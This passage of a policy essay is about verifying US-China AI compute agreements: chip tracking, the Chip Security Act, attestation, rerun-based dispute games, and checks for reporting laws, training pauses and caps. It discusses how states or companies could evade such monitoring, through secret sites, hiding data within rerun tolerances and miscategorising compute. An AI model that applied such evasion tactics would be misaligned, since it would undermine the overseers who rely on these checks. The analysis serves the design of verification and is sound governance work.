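Estimates of how long this will take depend on what engineers would have to build. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that one version of a FlexHEG would take less than two years to design and test, and that owners could then add it to their existing chips. Designing new silicon takes much longer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect special verification chips to take six to ten years, which would mean they are ready between 2032 and 2036. Even then, older chips would remain outside the system until the new ones replaced them.

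Baker and colleagues give no comparable date, but they expect that states could probably get around both built-in features and attached devices until research has made substantial progress. They think built-in features could eventually leave the smallest margins of error of any method, because no other method can observe the chip's work as completely.

### Tracking exported chips

In late 2026, political interest in chip security comes mainly from American efforts to stop smuggling. Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department one year after the law takes effect to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to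 a forbidden destination.

The check may not involve the chip at all. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three options: site inspections, statements from the company, and location signals from the chip. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that any one of them would be enough and that the Commerce Department would choose which. Rehman also objects that the text asks only for "periodic" inspections, which owners might be able to predict.

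The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia's representatives privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, that the company could meet the requirements, but they put nothing in writing.

On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the Chip Security Act and related measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His was the last approval needed to add the act and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The act had not become law as of 4 December, but it probably will, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for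 more than half a century.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds", companies that rent out GPUs, to use Fleet Intelligence if they are based outside the United States. The service lets them verify the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. It covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as six sites like the one in the Llama example. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement and no list of the chips it applies to.

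Location checks usually work by timing. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within one millisecond means the chip is at most 150 kilometres away. Network delays make the estimate less precise. Voltgrid News cites an estimate from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, but not two neighbouring data centres.

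A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, since customers can rent it from another country. The Commerce Department addressed this separately in November with rules on remote access, which require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

An AI agreement could use the same technology to keep a register of chips. But the American rules apply to exported American chips, and the information goes to the American government, so China would learn nothing about chips in the United States. Neither government would learn what any chip had computed.

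### Using reruns to test the chips

Attestation and reruns have nearly opposite weaknesses:

| | Attestation | Reruns and dispute games |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | Almost none | A few percent of the run for a sample, or a second full run |
| Undeclared work | Visible on every chip that reports honestly | Invisible |
| Hardware for the verifier | An ordinary computer | Enough chips that reproduce the prover's rounding |
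| Trust needed | The chip's designer and manufacturer, and its protection against its owner | One honest party |
| If the trust is misplaced | All reports from that type of chip become doubtful | A false result may stand in the run concerned |

States could use reruns to check the chips' reports. If the chips signed a hash of the model every 100 steps, the verifier could rerun a random sample of the segments between hashes and compare the results with the signed hashes. In a dispute over a mismatch, the referee wouldn't have to trust the chip that signed the hash. Each matching segment would give the verifier some evidence that the reports are accurate, without having to trust the chips' manufacturer.

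The signed reports would also help with reruns. Like the fingerprints in Shavit's proposal, they would tie each checkpoint to a particular machine. Chips could also sign a log of their memory errors as they occur. Fleet Intelligence already collects such errors to warn owners about failing parts. If a prover blamed a mismatch on a faulty chip, investigators could check whether that chip had reported faults before the dispute began.

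Reruns can't expose work that is missing from a chip's log, so the verifier would still need power meters and network taps. If a chip draws 700 watts while its log shows it as idle, it is either faulty or doing unlogged work, and the verifier can detect the mismatch without knowing the chip's design.

An agreement that combined these methods could keep working even if someone found a flaw in the chips. The verifier would stop relying on the chips' signatures and rerun more segments until the manufacturer fixed the problem, so it would need spare chips ready. Until then, it could check for undeclared work only with the meters and taps, which have much wider margins of error.

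## Which agreements a dispute process could serve

The six conditions for a dispute game are easier to meet under some agreements than others. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that the rules China and the United States negotiate will depend largely on which ones they can verify. The difficulty varies across three possible agreements: a national law under which companies report their compute, an international pause on training that lets data centres keep serving approved models, and an international cap on the size of training runs.

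### Companies report their compute to a regulator

Present laws rely on the developer's own count, but a recent proposal would add outside checks. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, suggests that AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute between uses such as AI research, safety research and serving customers. Auditors would verify the reports, ideally with government support. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the records this would need. Each company would keep a database of all its jobs, listing each job's chip-hours and details such as the type of chip, the model and the data. In their example, research to make models more capable takes 66% of a company's compute. To slow AI development, the company would cut this to 20% and use 51% to serve customers.

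An auditor could rerun a sample of the training jobs. Rerunning 300 random segments of 100 steps each would take about 790,000 chip-hours for a run the size of Meta's largest Llama 3. At $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $1.6 million, compared with about $53 million for the run itself. The auditor could rent the same type of chip from a cloud company, and the regulator could require developers to use deterministic software. The law could also make the auditor liable for leaks, much as it does for people who handle tax records. To make sure the auditor does the reruns, the regulator could occasionally include a segment it knows to be false.

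If the company disputed a mismatch, a dispute game would spare the judge from choosing between two expert witnesses on rounding. The court could then demand more records, question the company's staff under oath and impose a penalty. Under the EU's AI Act, fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $50 billion in revenue could therefore be fined up to $1.5 billion. By the simple deterrence formula for covert adversaries, that would deter cheating worth up to about $28 billion if the chance of detection is 95%, but only up to $46 million if the chance is 3%.

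The weakest condition is that the record has to cover all the machines. Lifland divides the auditors' task in two: checking that the visible compute was used as claimed, and checking that the company used no hidden compute. Reruns help only with the first. Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their audit would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under strong pressure to get around it. They argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the company's compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities research might be using 26%, which is 30% more than it reported. A regulator can narrow the gap with chip purchase records, cloud bills and whistleblower protections, all of which are easier to obtain at home than in a rival state.

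A rerun also can't show whether the company has put a job in the right category. The same training run might make a model both safer and more capable. Dean and Larsen propose a definition of capabilities research, but companies and regulators would still argue about borderline cases, as they do about which expenses count as research for tax purposes. These disputes would probably be more common than disputes about arithmetic, so a dispute game would work well but have only a small part in enforcing such a law.

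### States pause training but keep serving approved models

Under a pause, two states could agree on a list of approved models and exchange hashes of their weights. Each answer that leaves a data centre would then have to come from a model on the list. Network taps would hash the answers, and an auditing environment would recompute a random sample of them.

These checks need little computing. Suppose a site has 16,384 H100s, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, and an average answer has 1,000 tokens. The site would produce about 2.8 billion answers a day. If the verifier checked one in a million, it would rerun about 2,800 answers, which is as much work as a single chip does in 24 minutes. It would then have a 95% chance of catching a prover that had falsified three million answers, or about 0.1% of the day's total. Those answers would contain 3 billion tokens, compared with the 15.6 trillion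 on which Meta trained its Llama model. The calculation assumes that the reruns reproduce honest answers exactly and that no traffic bypasses the taps.

A complete ban on training also makes the other methods more useful, because a current probe that recognises training has then found a violation rather than a job that somebody needs to look up. States could also slow training by limiting the bandwidth between server racks. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates how low such a limit could be from Google's traffic of 480 trillion tokens a month on the equivalent of 3 million H100s. At that level of traffic, a rack of 100 chips would receive about 20 kilobytes of text a second, so a limit of 100 kilobytes a second would leave some room. Under that limit, one update for a model the size of Meta's would take 94 days to send.

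MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* explains that interconnect limits depend only on the amount and speed of communication, whereas network taps usually record the content. A state worried about its secrets might therefore accept interconnect limits before network taps.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* nevertheless concludes that current prototypes would probably be ineffective, mainly because reinforcement learning needs much less communication than other training. It suggests wiping memory frequently, accounting for more than 95% of the compute, or making reruns accurate enough that a prover could hide data in less than 0.01% of the output, compared with about 1% in current prototypes. Its author thinks any one of these would make training impractical with today's methods and probably buy at least a year. But this might not hold if AI systems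 were already speeding up the search for new training methods.

The weakest condition for a pause is again that the record must cover all the machines, but here the main danger is secret sites. Reruns and physical limits could leave very little room for cheating at declared sites, but they would have no effect at a site the verifier doesn't know about. A state that had moved 5% of its chips to such a site before the pause could keep training there.

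The checks also can't control what people do with the answers. An approved model can help researchers design better training methods without breaking the pause. Lifland argues that if an agreement delays training runs but not such research, unused improvements will build up and could cause a sudden burst of progress when training resumes. Other countries could also steal or copy the improvements in the meantime. To prevent this, states would have to restrict what approved models may be used for. A rerun can't enforce such a rule on its own, because somebody still has to read the reproduced answer and decide whether it was permitted.

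### States allow training below a cap

War on the Rocks describes a demanding cap agreement under which the United States and China would each declare in advance any training run above a set amount of compute, and could carry it out only under monitoring. A stricter agreement could prohibit such runs.

Suppose the cap is 10^25 FLOP per training run. At 40% utilisation, a site with 16,384 H100s would reach it in less than 18 days, so in 100 days it could complete either five legal runs of that size or one illegal run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The power bill would be about the same, and a current probe would detect training in both cases. To distinguish them, the verifier has to know which computations the chips performed, so reruns are more valuable under a cap than under either of the other agreements.

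Besides rerunning segments, the verifier would have to check where each run's starting weights came from. If a developer started from an existing model, the verifier would have to add that model's compute to the new run's. Otherwise the developer could declare one long run as several short ones. States would also have to decide whether to count the compute used to generate training data. They could make these rules definite enough for a dispute game, but negotiating the wording would take much longer than agreeing on a list of approved models.

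If the verifier reran 3% of each run, a cluster of 1,024 H100s would need about eight and a half days per run, or 42 days for all five. One cluster could therefore keep up with two such sites.

The table compares the sampling for each agreement at one site over 100 days. The false alarms are those that chip errors on either side would cause, at estimated rates from one error per 3.5 million chip-hours to one per 10,000.

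| Agreement | What the verifier reruns | Chip-hours for one verifier | Expected false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting law | 300 segments of one Llama-sized run | 790,000 | 0.5 to 160 |
| Training pause | 283,000 answers | 40 | Fewer than 0.01 |
| Training cap | 300 segments from each of five runs | 1 million | 0.6 to 210 |

Secret sites are as much of a problem for a cap as for a pause. But confidentiality is the condition most likely to prevent states from agreeing to a cap at all. Reruns would bring into the sealed room training methods that the developer is still using to compete. Under a pause, the room would hold only finished models and customers' requests. Those are sensitive too, but most of the training methods could stay out.

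States would also find it harder to arrange matching machines. If one state trained on Huawei chips and the other on Nvidia's, each would need enough of its rival's chips to repeat thousands of training steps. An emulator would be far too slow for that. Under a pause, a verifier could use an emulator to check a small sample of answers, once somebody had extended it to the models and chips in use.

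A cap would not check how capable the models are. As training methods improve, 10^25 FLOP will produce a more capable model, so states would need to lower the cap from time to time or test the models as well. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* doubts that checking totals such as training FLOP would be enough to prevent covert development.

War on the Rocks also sets out when two rivals would want such an agreement. Both would have to expect AI development to continue, and neither could believe that a small, temporary lead would become a lasting monopoly. The harm of having to catch up in an emergency would also have to outweigh the benefit of hiding a run. No matter how good the referee was, a state that expected a decisive advantage from being first would have a strong reason to cheat.

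### Whether to start with inference

Researchers disagree about how much effort to put into verifying a pause before they can verify training. In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. According to Lui's *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (2026), the scenario's verification plan proposes checking inference first and training later. Lui sees growing interest in this approach among verification researchers.

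The technical case for starting with inference is strong. An answer takes seconds to rerun, while rerunning a segment of training can occupy a thousand chips for hours. Chip errors would cause almost no false alarms, and the first prototypes of rerunning and cryptographic proofs already work on inference. States could also limit communication between chips without needing to understand the programs running on them.

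Inference checks could make a pause less disruptive, too. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that the tools aren't ready to deploy. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on means such as inspectors and satellites. Once the tools worked, the data centres could reopen to serve customers. Governments might join a pause much more readily if it didn't cut off hospitals and businesses from the AI they already use.

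Lui warns against putting all or most of the field's technical and political bets on inference-only verification, but doesn't claim that it is useless or that researchers should rush into training verification. Lui considers training checks more technically demanding, though they would let some training continue.

One reason to take this warning seriously is that governments may never agree to a pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 30 November that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", as Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland disagrees and wants a pause on AI research as soon as possible, followed by an attempt to negotiate an international deal. If Amodei's view prevails, governments might want a cap or a slower pace instead, and tools that can only confirm the absence of training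 would be of little use.

A pause also has to end at some point. States that wanted to resume training under agreed limits would need training checks immediately, and these take years to develop. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, for example, expect a proof of concept of their cryptographic design to take about three years. Without such checks, governments would have to choose between extending the pause and letting training resume unchecked.

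Another difficulty is that the boundary between training and inference is becoming less clear. Physical limits on communication are effective because training currently needs much more communication than inference does. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, there is no fundamental reason this must remain so. An agreement that relies on the difference could stop working even if everyone followed its rules.

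Much of the work would serve both kinds of agreement. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* notes that some verification tools can check several rules, while others can check only one claim. Bandwidth limits and memory wipes are mainly useful for a pause. Network taps, hashed records, sealed rooms and exact reruns would also be needed for a cap. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a combination of these as a platform for many rules.

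It therefore makes sense to deploy inference checks first, while building the parts they share with training checks so that they can later handle training. Researchers would also have to start early on the parts that only training checks need, particularly reproducible software for very large clusters and sealed rooms big enough for a thousand chips or more. If they started only once a pause had begun, the pause might have to last much longer than governments intended.

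### The first test systems

Two companies are building systems that could test some of this. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, says it is creating a pilot, on a rack of Nvidia H200s, that combines network taps with DiFR, the method for comparing AI answers with a trusted copy of the model. It is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and memory wipes. MIRI reports that Ulyssean prototyped network taps in 2025 and Amodo did so in 2026.

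Lucid Computing, a startup, operates a test site with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. According to a joint account by Lucid and Amodo, a government-funded red team, which attacks the system to find weaknesses, has technical authority over the test plan. The team also publishes its results, including negative ones. This matters because a company that sells verification tools has a reason to choose tests its product will pass.

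Amodo doesn't give start dates or results for either project. Its account refers to an event on 28 July 2026, so Amodo published it after that date. Neither description mentions a referee or a dispute between two verifiers. DiFR accepts small differences, so a prover and a verifier could disagree about whether an unusual result had an innocent cause. A useful next test would give two teams conflicting records and check whether a referee could find the false calculation without seeing confidential information about the model.

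### Politics in December 2026

Amodo's account refers to an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, report that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed it. The signers ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Employees' signatures don't commit their companies to anything, and the letter doesn't specify an agreement that the tools would enforce.

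Amodei's November essay goes further on domestic rules. According to Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's proposed principles for legislation include testing and auditing, outside evaluators with employee-like access, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Evaluators with that much access could carry out the reruns for a reporting law. But these proposals are not law, and a speed limit would need a precise definition before anyone could check it by rerunning a computation.

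International commitments are less specific. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States and China did not sign it. The signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The call sets no common limits on risk, so a referee would have little to enforce.

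Asia Society expects the AI dialogue that China and the United States agreed to in May 2026 to need at least one to two years. It thinks the result will be a flexible arrangement with several layers, such as political oversight and technical channels between expert bodies, instead of a single arms-control treaty. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has suggested a standing channel for reviewing incidents, but this is still only a proposal.

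A promise about military AI would be even harder to check by rerunning a computation. In November 2024, for example, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A promise like that concerns who gives an order, so a verifier has no declared computation to repeat.

On 24 November, Shih and colleagues, a group of Chinese and Western researchers, published a paper that may be the most direct preparation for US-China verification. They discuss how to turn broad goals into checkable claims, and describe three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Reruns would probably need elements of all three. Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms vary in maturity, and that finding arrangements both countries could accept will take more research, testing and work with public authorities and companies.

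None of these commitments or talks appears to include a procedure for settling technical disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* also objects that the AI Futures Project's scenario has plenty of detail on making compute visible to governments but no actual decision procedures. The two governments could start with a much smaller step than a treaty by asking their experts to agree on how to investigate a mismatch in a rerun of an openly published model.
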